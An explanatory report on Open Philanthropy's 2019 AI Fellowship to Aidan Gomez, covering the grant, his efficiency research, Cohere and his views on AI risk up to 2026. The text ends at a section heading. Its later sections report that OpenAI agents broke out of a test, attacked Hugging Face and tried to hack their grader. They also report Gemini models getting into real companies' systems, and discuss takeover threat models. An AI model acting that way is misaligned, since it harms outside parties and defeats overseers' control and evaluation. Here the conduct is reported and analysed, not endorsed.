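# The 2019 Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship to Aidan Gomez, later co-founder of Cohere

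## The 2019 award and why Open Philanthropy made it

In May 2019 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy named Aidan Gomez, a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Oxford, as one of eight AI Fellows. The fellowship paid for several years of doctoral study and was part of Open Philanthropy's work on the risks of advanced AI. Gomez had already co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. In 2019 he also co-founded Cohere, which builds such models.

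Open Philanthropy meant the fellowship to improve the long-term outcomes of AI. The case interests people who follow AI safety funding because Gomez went on to run a company that makes AI more capable and to dismiss the extinction scenarios that worried the funder. Whether that counts against the fellowship depends on what the money changed, and there is little public information about this. The public record contains a total for the whole class and a paragraph about Gomez, but no figure for his share.

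### A funder worried about advanced AI

Open Philanthropy began in late 2011 as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in 2017, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to do good). Good Ventures has supplied most of its money. It is now called Coefficient Giving.

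Open Philanthropy's interest in AI predates the fellowship by a few years. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, made the case for it in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, which would bring about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, would be developed within 20 years. He thought the main catastrophic risks were that authoritarians or terrorists might misuse it, or that a very capable system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its designers never intended. He did not think a catastrophic accident of the second kind was likely overall, but he thought a large bet was justified because the stakes were high and little money and few people were devoted to the problem.

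Karnofsky observed that the few organisations working on these risks had little overlap with mainstream machine learning, which gave its researchers little reason to engage with the risks. He wanted leading researchers in the field to take leading roles in thinking about them. He thought philanthropy was well suited to supporting a growing field slowly and steadily, which meant backing people for their leadership and mission before they had immediate plans for impact. A fellowship for gifted students looks like a direct application of this argument. It pays for the studies of people who will probably matter in machine learning anyway, in the hope that some of them will take the risks seriously.

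Two other points in the essay make the choice of Gomez less odd than it looks in hindsight. Karnofsky expected the consequences of AI progress to be mostly good, so he had no general objection to people who advanced it. He also classed the work as "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. He did warn that it would be easy to do harm in this cause while trying to do good, but his example was alarmist media coverage leading to bad regulation, not a grantee who sped up the technology.

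### Gomez in May 2019

Gomez earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Toronto, where Roger Grosse supervised him. He also worked with Geoffrey Hinton and Łukasz Kaiser at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. At Oxford, Yarin Gal and Yee Whye Teh supervised his doctorate, and he remained a student researcher at Google Brain, now working with Jakob Uszkoreit. He also led a research group, FOR.ai. AI Grant, a funding programme for AI projects, lists him as a fellow for a project that used neural networks to crack ciphers.

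Gomez was a 20-year-old intern at Google when he co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) with seven others, including Kaiser and Uszkoreit. The paper introduced the transformer, a neural network that takes in text as a series of pieces, each a word or part of a word. For each piece, it calculates how relevant the others are and mixes in information from the relevant ones, a step called attention. Most earlier language networks processed text one piece at a time, but a transformer can process all the pieces of a training text at once. This suits modern chips and made it practical to train far larger networks on far more text.

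By 2019, Gomez had a strong research record, good supervisors and ties to one of the best industrial AI laboratories. None of his research was on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

### The grant

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page for the 2019 class puts the total at about $2,325,000 over five years for eight fellows, chosen from more than 175 applicants. That is about $290,000 a fellow and an acceptance rate of under 5%. Daniel Dewey was the grant investigator, the staff member responsible for the case. Open Philanthropy called the total an estimate because future tuition costs and exchange rates were uncertain. The exchange-rate caveat is standard wording used in other years too, but in 2019 it clearly applied to Gomez, the only one of the eight at a university outside the United States.

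The University of Oxford's *Aidan Gomez awarded Open Philanthropy Fellowship*, an undated notice, gives a different total of approximately $2,000,000. That could be an earlier estimate or a rounder number, and the difference is too small to matter much here.

Open Philanthropy said it chose the fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in putting AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" at the centre of their work. Only the last criterion is specific to the funder's cause, and it is loose enough that a student could meet it without believing that AI might kill everyone or planning to work on safety. Fellows had what Open Philanthropy called a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable and to act on their own view of what would improve the outcomes of AI. Open Philanthropy also wanted to build a community, and planned gatherings once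 or twice a year where fellows could hear about each other's work and get to know other researchers with similar interests.

In its profile of Gomez, Open Philanthropy wrote that he was looking for ways to scale single neural networks "towards trillions of parameters" and hundreds of tasks. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion, so a trillion would have been more than 600 times as many. Open Philanthropy also described Gomez as taking a "humanist stance" on the applications of machine learning and their risks, but did not explain the phrase.

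Most of the other seven profiles describe work that is clearly relevant to AI safety. Smitha Milli wanted to build systems that fit human values better, Siddharth Karamcheti wanted agents that act safely around people, and Andrew Ilyas and Julius Adebayo worked on reliability. Max Simchowitz's work on learning over time was more general. Gomez's profile is the only one of the eight whose stated technical aim was bigger networks. That is capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to run. Dewey reviewed the page before it went up, so Open Philanthropy knew that it was backing someone who worked on scale.

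What Open Philanthropy hoped Gomez would do about risk is less clear. It later asked fellowship applicants for a two-page research statement and told them that their motives and reasoning could be more revealing than their immediate plans. If it judged the 2019 applications the same way, Gomez's statement may have mattered a good deal, but the statement is not public.

### What a fellow received

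The calls for applications that followed the 2019 award offered a yearly $40,000 stipend and $10,000 in research support, plus tuition and fees, each year up to the fifth year of the doctorate. GradFund, the Rutgers University office that helps graduate students find funding, lists these terms in its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* entry for the 2020 class, which had a deadline of 25 October 2019. The UCSB GradPost, a newsletter for graduate students in Santa Barbara, repeated them a year later, and Bergal (2021) gave the same terms in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, which announced the call for the 2022 class.

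Gomez applied under an earlier call, so his terms were probably similar to these but may have differed. The terms are at least consistent with the total awarded in 2019. If the eight fellows had an average of four funded years left, their stipends and research money would have cost $1.6 million. The remaining $725,000 or so would have covered tuition at about $23,000 a year each, which is plausible for a mix of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford. On the same terms Gomez, who began his doctorate in 2018, could have received $200,000 in stipend and research money over four years, plus Oxford's fees.

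According to a version of Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship* page from 2021 or later, the fellowship did not require internships, limit where fellows could intern or claim their intellectual property. Fellows could change topic within AI, move their funding to another university, or defer it during an internship. If someone wanted to work outside academia, Open Philanthropy would do its best to keep supporting them. These rules would not have stopped a fellow from helping to start a company, though they date from after Gomez's selection.

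The selection criteria also narrowed after Gomez's award. The 2020 call was open to "any research topic within AI". On the later page, Open Philanthropy asked for students interested in research that makes advanced AI less likely to pose a global catastrophic risk, and for a compelling explanation of how their work would do so. An applicant whose main project was scaling would have had a harder time under that wording.

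### Five classes, then a pause

Open Philanthropy's grants database lists five classes of fellows, from 2018 to 2022. The averages in the table below are the totals divided by the number of fellows, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 | $180,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 | $290,000 |
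| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not given | $1,840,000 | $170,000 |

In total, that is about $8.7 million for 40 people. Gomez's class cost the most, both in total and per person. The averages are a poor measure of generosity, because a student near the end of a doctorate costs less to fund than one at the start. In 2022 Open Philanthropy also split the cost of five fellows equally with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The fellowship became more competitive after Gomez's year. Open Philanthropy accepted fewer than 3% of applicants for 2020 and about 1% for 2021.

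The April 2022 class was the last. Open Philanthropy later posted a notice on the fellowship page saying that the programme was not taking applications that year and was "on pause until further notice". It gave no date or reason. The previous calls for applications had all gone out in the autumn, so the pause probably began in autumn 2022 or soon after. The notice was still up after the organisation changed its name.

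Lack of money may be the explanation, but it seems at least as likely that other programmes had made the fellowship less necessary. Alexander Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. But he also reported that grants rose that year from roughly $400 million to over $650 million, with growth in the long-term causes that include AI, and cutting a fellowship that cost a million or two per class would have saved relatively little. By then Open Philanthropy was running open calls that paid for scholarships and for alignment projects (research on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), and it already considered every fellowship applicant for a separate early-career fund that could cover graduate study. Berger's review does not mention the fellowship, so both explanations are guesses.

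A discrepancy in the 2021 figures is relevant to Gomez. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* entry lists five fellows and $1,300,000 for that year, while Open Philanthropy lists four fellows and $1,000,000 but still profiles five people on the same page. Probably one of the five declined or gave up the award, and Open Philanthropy corrected the count and the total but left the profiles unchanged. The $300,000 difference is about the size of one award. For 2018, Good Ventures lists $1,135,000 for the same seven fellows, $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy therefore seems to have revised its totals, at least sometimes, as costs became clearer.

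There is no such discrepancy for 2019, when Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both list eight fellows and $2,325,000. If Gomez had declined the fellowship at the outset, one might expect a correction like the one for 2021, so its absence is mild evidence that he took up the award. It is much weaker evidence that he received all of the money. The published sums are estimates of what Open Philanthropy expected to spend, not records of payment, and nobody outside the organization knows whether it revised them when a fellow took leave, deferred or stopped early. Cassidy Laidlaw, a fellow in the 2022 class, for example, deferred the start until 2023. The 2019 figures could be the same even if Gomez drew less than planned once Cohere took up his time.

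## Gomez's doctoral research, 2018 to 2024

Gomez began his doctorate at Oxford in 2018, paused it to start Cohere, and reportedly received the degree in 2024. Much of his doctoral research aimed to reduce the computing resources needed to train or run neural networks. A smaller part dealt with how a model can detect inputs it cannot handle reliably. None of the research was about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI ends humanity or its future.

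### A doctorate alongside a company

*Aidan Gomez*, a profile page from OATML, Yarin Gal's research group at Oxford, dates his doctorate from 2018 to 2023. According to the Wikipedia article *Aidan Gomez*, he paused his studies to launch Cohere and received the degree in 2024. The evidence for that year is his May 2024 post, "Very excited to embark upon my industrial career", presumably a joke, since he had been running Cohere for years. He may have left the group or submitted his thesis in 2023 and graduated the following spring, but this is a guess. *Commissioner — Aidan Gomez*, a biography from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also credits him with an Oxford PhD. Neither OATML nor Gomez's own website gives a thesis title.

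The dates of the pause are not public either. OATML still called Gomez a doctoral student in November 2021, two years after Cohere began. After the 2017 internship, he worked at Google Brain from January to September 2018 and again from February to September 2019, according to his entry in LittleSis, a database of influential people. He was joint first author of a paper released in October 2020 and a middle author on every later paper, which suggests that research stopped being his main job around then.

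Gomez founded his research group, FOR.ai, in 2017, before starting his doctorate. It helped people learn machine learning research by working on projects together, and offered them resources, mentors and contacts between universities and industry. Three of his co-authors on the first paper described below were members, including Ivan Zhang, who later co-founded Cohere with Gomez and Nick Frosst. Cohere's research lab, now called Cohere Labs, grew out of FOR.ai and was still publishing papers in October 2026.

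It is hard to connect particular papers to the fellowship. None of the three papers explained below acknowledges Open Philanthropy, but this is weak evidence about who paid for Gomez's time, because two of them acknowledge no funder at all and the third mentions only a British research council's grant to a co-author. OATML also lists him as a recipient of Oxford's Clarendon Scholarship, so Open Philanthropy was probably not his only source of support. His other papers from 2019 onwards can only be described as work from the fellowship years.

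### Targeted dropout

A neural network is easier to train if it has more weights than the task needs. Weights are the parameters that set how strongly one unit affects another. Developers can remove the surplus after training, usually by deleting the weights closest to zero. This is called pruning. But ordinary training doesn't prevent the network from depending on those weights, so deleting them can sharply reduce its accuracy.

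Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019) adapted dropout to this problem in *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*. Ordinary dropout switches off random units or weights at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Targeted dropout switches off only weights that pruning would probably remove. At each step it ranks the weights by size, marks the smallest ones, a fraction γ of the total, as candidates, and switches off each candidate with probability α. On average, a fraction 1 − γα of the weights stays on.

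Suppose γ and α are both one half, and ten weights feed into one unit, with sizes 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7. The five smallest are candidates for dropping. Each has an even chance of being off at this step, so on average 2.5 are off. If 0.1 and 0.3 are dropped, the network makes its prediction with the other eight weights, and training adjusts only those eight. All ten then return and are ranked again. If the 0.4 weight turns out to be useful and grows to 0.7, it overtakes the 0.6 weight, which becomes a candidate instead. The method drops candidates at random because a small weight that was always off could never grow. When training ends, the developer permanently deletes the five smallest weights, which were often off during training.

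Gomez and colleagues tested the method by pruning a 32-layer network for image recognition and a transformer for English-to-German translation. The table below shows the results. The image test, CIFAR-10, has ten classes, so random guessing scores about 10%. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100.

| Weights removed | Image accuracy, ordinary training | Image accuracy, targeted dropout | Translation BLEU, ordinary training | Translation BLEU, targeted dropout |
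|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.7% | 92.5% | 26.0 | 26.5 |
| 50% | 92.2% | 92.5% | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| 70% | 81.9% | 92.6% | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| 80% | 32.0% | 92.5% | 0.2 | 12.4 |
| 90% | 14.6% | 92.5% | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The striking image results depend on choosing γ and α with the eventual pruning in mind. The table uses γ = 0.9 and α = 0.75. With both at one half, as in the example above, accuracy after removing 90% of the weights was only 28%. When the researchers instead deleted a random 90% of the weights before training and trained the rest, the network still reached 90.7%, against 92.5% for a version of targeted dropout that raised γ and α gradually. Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from how much accuracy an ordinary network loses when it is pruned suddenly. The advantage over training a sparser network from the start was about two percentage points, though it grew to eight when only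 1% of the weights remained.

The practical savings are also smaller than the percentages suggest. Deleting scattered weights speeds up a network only if it is very sparse and the software can skip the deleted weights. Deleting whole units saves more computation, but accuracy drops sooner. On the same image task, the best setting had 90% accuracy with 70% of units deleted, but only 34% with 80% deleted.

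Gomez presented an early version of the paper at a workshop in December 2018, and the full version appeared in the month of the award, so the fellowship can't have paid for the work. Pruning remains an active field, but developers who want to shrink a large language model now more often store its weights at lower precision.

### Interlocking backpropagation

*Interlocking Backpropagation* (Gomez, Key and colleagues, 2020) is the paper closest to the interest in scale that Open Philanthropy described. Four of its seven authors, including Gomez, listed Cohere as an affiliation.

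When a model is too large for one chip, developers split it into consecutive modules and put each on its own chip. In normal, end-to-end training, data passes forward through every module to produce a prediction, and an error signal then travels back through them all to adjust their weights. After its forward pass, the chip with the first module sits idle until the signal returns.

One remedy is local learning. Each module gets a small extra network that makes a prediction, and the module learns from the error in that prediction without waiting for later modules. This is fast but reduces accuracy, because an early module may discard information that its own crude prediction doesn't need but a later module could have used.

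Interlocking backpropagation is a compromise between local learning and end-to-end training. In the 2-wise version, each module learns from the prediction error of the next one, so module 1 learns from the error at module 2, and module 2 from the error at module 3. Because these pairs overlap, the error at the last module still indirectly influences the first. In the *N*-wise version, module *k* learns from the error at module *k* + *N* − 1. Setting *N* to 1 gives local learning, and setting it to the number of modules gives end-to-end training.

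If a pass through one module takes one unit of time in either direction, an end-to-end step through four modules takes eight units, four forward and four back. A 2-wise step takes four. With twenty modules, an end-to-end step would take forty units, while a 2-wise step would still take four. Real systems already reduce the waiting by pipelining, which splits each batch of data into pieces so that several chips can work at once. Gomez and colleagues predicted that adding 2-wise training would give a speed-up of about 50% over pipelining alone on 15 or more chips.

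On images, interlocking training sometimes beat standard end-to-end training. A 32-layer network trained this way scored 78.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.7% for end-to-end training and 75.0% for local learning. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, 2-wise training scored 74.5%, below the 75.6% for end-to-end training, but 3-wise training reached 76.3%.

The language results mattered most for Cohere, but they were less clear. The researchers trained transformers similar to GPT-2, made up of three to six modules. End-to-end training predicted text better after the same number of steps, but worse after the same amount of time. In an eight-day run with four modules, 2-wise training was ahead of it throughout because its steps took less than half as long. However, plain local learning was also ahead of end-to-end training throughout, and each result came from a single run.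 The method saves time but not necessarily energy, since every module does *N* backward passes where end-to-end training needs one.

The paper came out in a journal in 2022. Most published methods for training large language models still use end-to-end training, with pipelining and other ways of dividing the work, probably because developers spending millions on a single run don't want to risk a worse model in exchange for faster training steps.

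### Choosing what to train on

Gomez had a much smaller part in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022). He is the eighth of eleven authors, and his stated contribution was advising two colleagues on early experiments with language models. An earlier workshop version of the same title (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021) called the approach Goldilocks Selection because it looks for examples that are "just right".

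Training data from the web contains many examples that a model has already mastered and many with wrong or ambiguous labels. Concentrating on the examples the model finds hardest avoids the easy ones but picks up the mislabelled ones. The method, RHO-LOSS, tells hard examples from hopeless ones with the help of a second, smaller model, trained on data set aside for the purpose. Each example gets a score:

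score = loss under the current model − loss under the small model

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an example's label, so it is high when that probability is low. The score is the current model's loss minus the small model's loss. In an example with invented numbers, the current model gives the first of three photographs' labels a probability of 0.95 and the small model gives it 0.8. The score is 0.05 − 0.22 = −0.17, and the current model has little left to learn from that photograph. The second photograph has the wrong label, and both models give that label a probability of 0.05, so both losses are 3.00 and the score is zero. For the third, the current model gives 0.2 and the small model 0.7, so the score is 1.61 − 0.36 = 1.25. The third photograph has the highest score and is therefore chosen for training, whereas a method that used only the current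 model's loss would have chosen the mislabelled one.

In practice, the small model scores the whole training set once, in advance. At each step, the computer then draws a large random batch, calculates the current model's losses, and trains on the tenth of the batch with the highest scores. Mindermann and colleagues derived the formula from probability theory, as an estimate of how much training on an example would reduce the model's error on unseen data. They then used several approximations to reduce the computation. In a test on handwritten digits, the ranking with all the approximations had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking from the most faithful version, so the method's results support it more than the derivation does.

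They tested RHO-LOSS on seven datasets, five of images and two of text. The main result was on Clothing-1M, a set of over a million pictures of clothes from the web, many of them wrongly labeled. Averaged over five network designs, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection, and final accuracy was about two percentage points higher. The step count overstates the reduction in computation, because the computer has to score ten examples for every one it trains on. Total computation, including the small model's training, fell by a factor of 2.7. Gains were smaller on most of the cleaner datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, RHO-LOSS reached 80% accuracy in 39 passes through the data, compared with 79 passes for random selection.

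Researchers still work on the same problem, using different scores. *Learning What Matters* (2025) selects examples of medium difficulty for a model that handles images and text. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) ranks tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from rewards. Each task's score is the room left for improvement multiplied by the progress seen so far.

### Safety or capabilities?

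OATML lists eleven pieces of work by Gomez, counting a preprint and its journal version as one, and Gomez also lists a competition entry on predicting Twitter engagement. Four of the twelve are about efficiency. Three of those are mentioned above, and the fourth is SliceOut, a variant of dropout that switches off neighbouring units together so that the chip can work with smaller blocks of numbers. In *Improving compute efficacy frontiers with SliceOut*, Notin, Gomez and colleagues (2020) reported savings of 10–40% in training time and memory. Two other works are about uncertainty, and two use AI to study proteins and the effects of genetic variants. The remaining four include a new network design and a study of why some networks cope better than others with unfamiliar data.

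The work on uncertainty comes closest to safety research. In *Wat zei je?*, Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) tried to detect when a translation system was given sentences unlike those in its training data. They trained a transformer on 4.6 million pairs of German and English sentences, then gave it Dutch, which looks similar to German. They translated each sentence several times with dropout still on, so that a slightly different network produced each translation, and measured how much the translations disagreed. In a test set that was half German and half Dutch, most of the German sentences fell in the half with less disagreement. A system like this could send sentences to a human translator when its own translations are uncertain. The other uncertainty paper compared methods for deciding which eye scans a doctor should check.

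These are useful safeguards against ordinary mistakes, but a system that pursues the wrong goal with full confidence would pass such a test. None of the twelve pieces addresses that danger. The only risk Mindermann and colleagues discuss in their ethics statement is that data selection might worsen performance for minority groups. Gomez also lists a talk called "An Imminent Threat From AI", but it is about the harm recommender systems do to people's wellbeing. The talk may be a clue to the "humanist stance" Open Philanthropy saw in him.

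Efficiency research can serve safety as well as capabilities, because cheaper training can let a university group run safety experiments it couldn't otherwise afford. But Notin and colleagues described the purpose of efficiency work as getting the best model from a given amount of computing power, and a company that cuts its training costs can spend the savings on a bigger model. Given Gomez's stated interest in scale and his job at Cohere, building bigger models was the likelier use of his research. The effect was probably small either way, since none of the four efficiency methods became a standard part of training large language models. The transformer, his one contribution that clearly changed the field, came two years before the award.

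## Cohere and Gomez's public views on AI risk, 2019 to 2026

Gomez founded Cohere in 2019 with Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst. All three had studied computer science in Toronto, according to the University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni* (2026). Accounts of the founding usually give only the year, but Gomez worked at Google Brain until September 2019, so the company probably started in earnest that autumn, a few months after the fellowship award. No public evidence shows whether he was already planning it when he applied for the fellowship.

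### What Cohere became

Cohere sells language models and software built on them to businesses and governments. Its Command models write text, its Embed and Rerank models help customers search their own documents, and its North platform automates office work. Customers can run these products on their own computers, so they don't have to send sensitive data to an outside company. In Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026), Gomez said that Cohere was not trying to compete at the very frontier. He called the spending contest there "a losing race" and thought models were already good enough for about 90% of what companies wanted from them.

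In 2022 Cohere revived Gomez's old research group, FOR.ai, as a lab called Cohere For AI, now Cohere Labs. The lab runs a programme for people new to research, an open-science community and a grants scheme, and it develops Aya, a family of multilingual models.

Cohere has grown quickly. In August 2025 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion. In April 2026 it announced a deal to acquire the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times put the combined company's value at around $20 billion. Aleph Alpha seems to account for only about a tenth of the combined business.

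On 29 October 2026 the Canadian government said it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere in return for shares. Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, converts this to about US$1.14 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia, the telecoms company Bell and the German retailer Schwarz Group are also investing. Potter (2026), in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*, reports that the whole round could reach $7 billion, presumably also in Canadian dollars. The government will pay in stages. In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030 and continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

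### 2023: "an absurd use of our time"

Gomez made his best-known remarks on human extinction in June 2023, in a Financial Times interview summarised in Mollman (2023), *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*. He criticised an open letter from that March, signed by Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others, that asked for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He thought that nobody could implement such a pause, and that a takeover by a superintelligent AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) was extremely unlikely. He called spending all our time debating it "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space".

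Gomez named two risks that he considered real. The first was bot farms, which could now flood social media with accounts that nobody could tell from human ones. He argued that people come to accept ideas they see repeatedly, especially if everyone around them seems to agree, so whoever controls the bots can shape opinion by faking a consensus. He wanted platforms to verify that their users are human. The second risk was medical advice from chatbots, which sometimes make things up. He wanted a doctor to oversee such advice.

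In a July 2023 interview, Axios' *What they're saying*, Gomez singled out Britain's work on AI regulation as the most impressive, so he was not against regulation at the time.

Around the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, Gomez softened his position on long-term risks. He told the Guardian that researchers should study them, including existential ones, but that they distracted public policy from more immediate harms. This is easier to defend than his June position because it allows for the kind of research Open Philanthropy wanted to support and objects only to politicians spending their time on these risks.

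Gomez's tone was harsher three weeks after the summit. OpenAI's board, which included supporters of effective altruism, had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company had rehired him five days later. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere’s CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023) reported that Gomez wrote to Cohere's staff on 22 November about the movement's "self righteousness". He argued that people who believe they are uniquely qualified to save humanity "tend to be willing to take extreme actions towards that end", and said Cohere was not distracted by stories about "doomsdays and terminators". The letter also praised Cohere for turning down money from cloud providers that came with conditions, so it was partly a pitch for the company.

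The complaint about effective altruism had some force that month, since a jury had just convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, of fraud. OpenAI is a weaker example, because its board said it had fired Altman for a lack of candour, not to protect humanity from AI. Even if effective altruists are as self-righteous as Gomez thinks, AI could still be dangerous. Bloomberg's report does not mention that Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement, had chosen Gomez as a fellow four years earlier.

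### 2026: real risks, wrong rule-makers

By June 2026 Gomez thought much more highly of the technology. When Eric Newcomer asked him on Newcomer Pod whether AGI had arrived, he answered "in many respects, yes" and said that models could exceed human ability on basically any problem developers applied them to.

Gomez mainly warned that democracies depend on a few large companies, nearly all American, for most of their technology, which he called a "single point of failure". As an example, he cited the US government's recent decision to cut off foreign access to an Anthropic model. He also worried about jobs. Cheaper software might increase demand for the people who make it, but he pointed out that today's AI is much more like a human being than a loom is, so it might displace more workers than earlier machines did. He suggested planning for retraining, job guarantees and perhaps a basic income.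 He did not mention loss of control over AI.

That summer he favoured international rules. According to Fortune, he said that leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit had largely agreed that democracies should coordinate on standards. In his opinion piece, *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (Gomez, 2026), he presented the alternatives as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom".

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test and attacked another company. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

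Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

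The middle step raises an antitrust problem, because competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are agreeing to compete less, whatever their motives. Amodei therefore asked the US government to mediate or to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Altman and Musk backed the call for a slowdown within hours (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

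Gomez replied the next day on Cohere's website with *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He wrote that he did not downplay the risks, and that attacks on computer systems were getting cheaper faster than defences were improving. He said that "AI needs guardrails" and that the dispute was over who writes them. He called the leading companies' request "a cartel by any other name".

He supported this with two historical examples. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose credit ratings would count under its rules, but published no criteria for adding others. Bond issuers paid these firms to rate their bonds. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. In 1985 European car makers obtained an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were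 too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and service.

Gomez repeated the charge on 15 September at an investment summit in Toronto. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) summarises his remarks, and a French version, L'Écho de Laval's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026), includes more of them. He said people should be wary whenever a chief executive asks for antitrust law to be relaxed in the company's favour. He added that the risks were real, but that a few Silicon Valley companies should not dictate how the world protects itself.

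Gomez still disagreed with the people he had criticised in 2023. Kervin (2026) reports in *AI companies need to show their work* that he again challenged predictions of doom at ALL IN, a Canadian AI conference. The main changes were that he now counted cyberattacks among the serious risks and mainly criticised Cohere's biggest competitors.

Over the years, Gomez has claimed that an AI takeover is improbable, that talking about one takes attention away from nearer harms, and that dominant companies should not write the rules. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

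### Is a takeover improbable?

This was reasonable to say in 2023, and Amodei now partly agrees. He thinks a pause made little sense then because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He bases his case on what has happened since.

The best evidence is the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the incident in August. Amodei cites it and writes that the agents acted as a devoted collective that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. In another case, according to Mills, Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had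 got into the systems of three real companies during a test in May.

None of these agents tried to take over anything, and the damage was small. But a takeover would need roughly four things: a goal that nobody intended, cooperation between many agents, attacks on outsiders, and enough skill to defeat every attempt to stop them. The Hugging Face attack had the first three. Gomez can still argue that the fourth is far off, since defenders have powerful models too and some security experts consider Amodei's internet forecast far-fetched. But that argument is awkward for him because he has said that AI can already outdo people at almost anything.

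Nobody can reliably quantify the risk. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Trent (2026). Trent's blog post, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, treats such warnings as marketing. Hubinger's figure and Gomez's "improbable" are both personal judgements.

A risk can also be improbable without being negligible, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance would mean an expected toll of about eight million lives. Karnofsky based his 2016 case for funding this work on the same reasoning. The debate would be absurd only if the probability were far lower than that, and after 2026 it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that it is.

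### Does it crowd out nearer harms?

Ministers have limited time, so a summit about extinction leaves them less time to discuss bot farms. Some remedies for the two problems also don't overlap. Checking that social media users are human, for example, would help a lot against fake accounts but very little against a system that escapes its developer's control.

But many remedies overlap. Independent testing before release can catch both a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and a model that hacks its way out of a test. Safety institutes are another example. Britain announced the first one at the 2023 summit, during the debate that Gomez called a distraction. The Prime Minister of Canada now lists Cohere's work with Canada's institute among the conditions of the government's investment.

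The distinction between near and distant risks has also become less clear. The attack on Hugging Face was a crime-like intrusion at a real company, the kind of present harm Gomez wanted politicians to deal with, and it was also a loss of control over AI agents. His own example in September, that a model which finds flaws in your code can find them in someone else's, also fits both categories. His argument that attention to extinction crowds out work on other risks was plausible in 2023, though he offered no evidence that this had happened. The argument is weaker now, and he relied on it much less in his September essay.

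### Should the leading companies write the rules?

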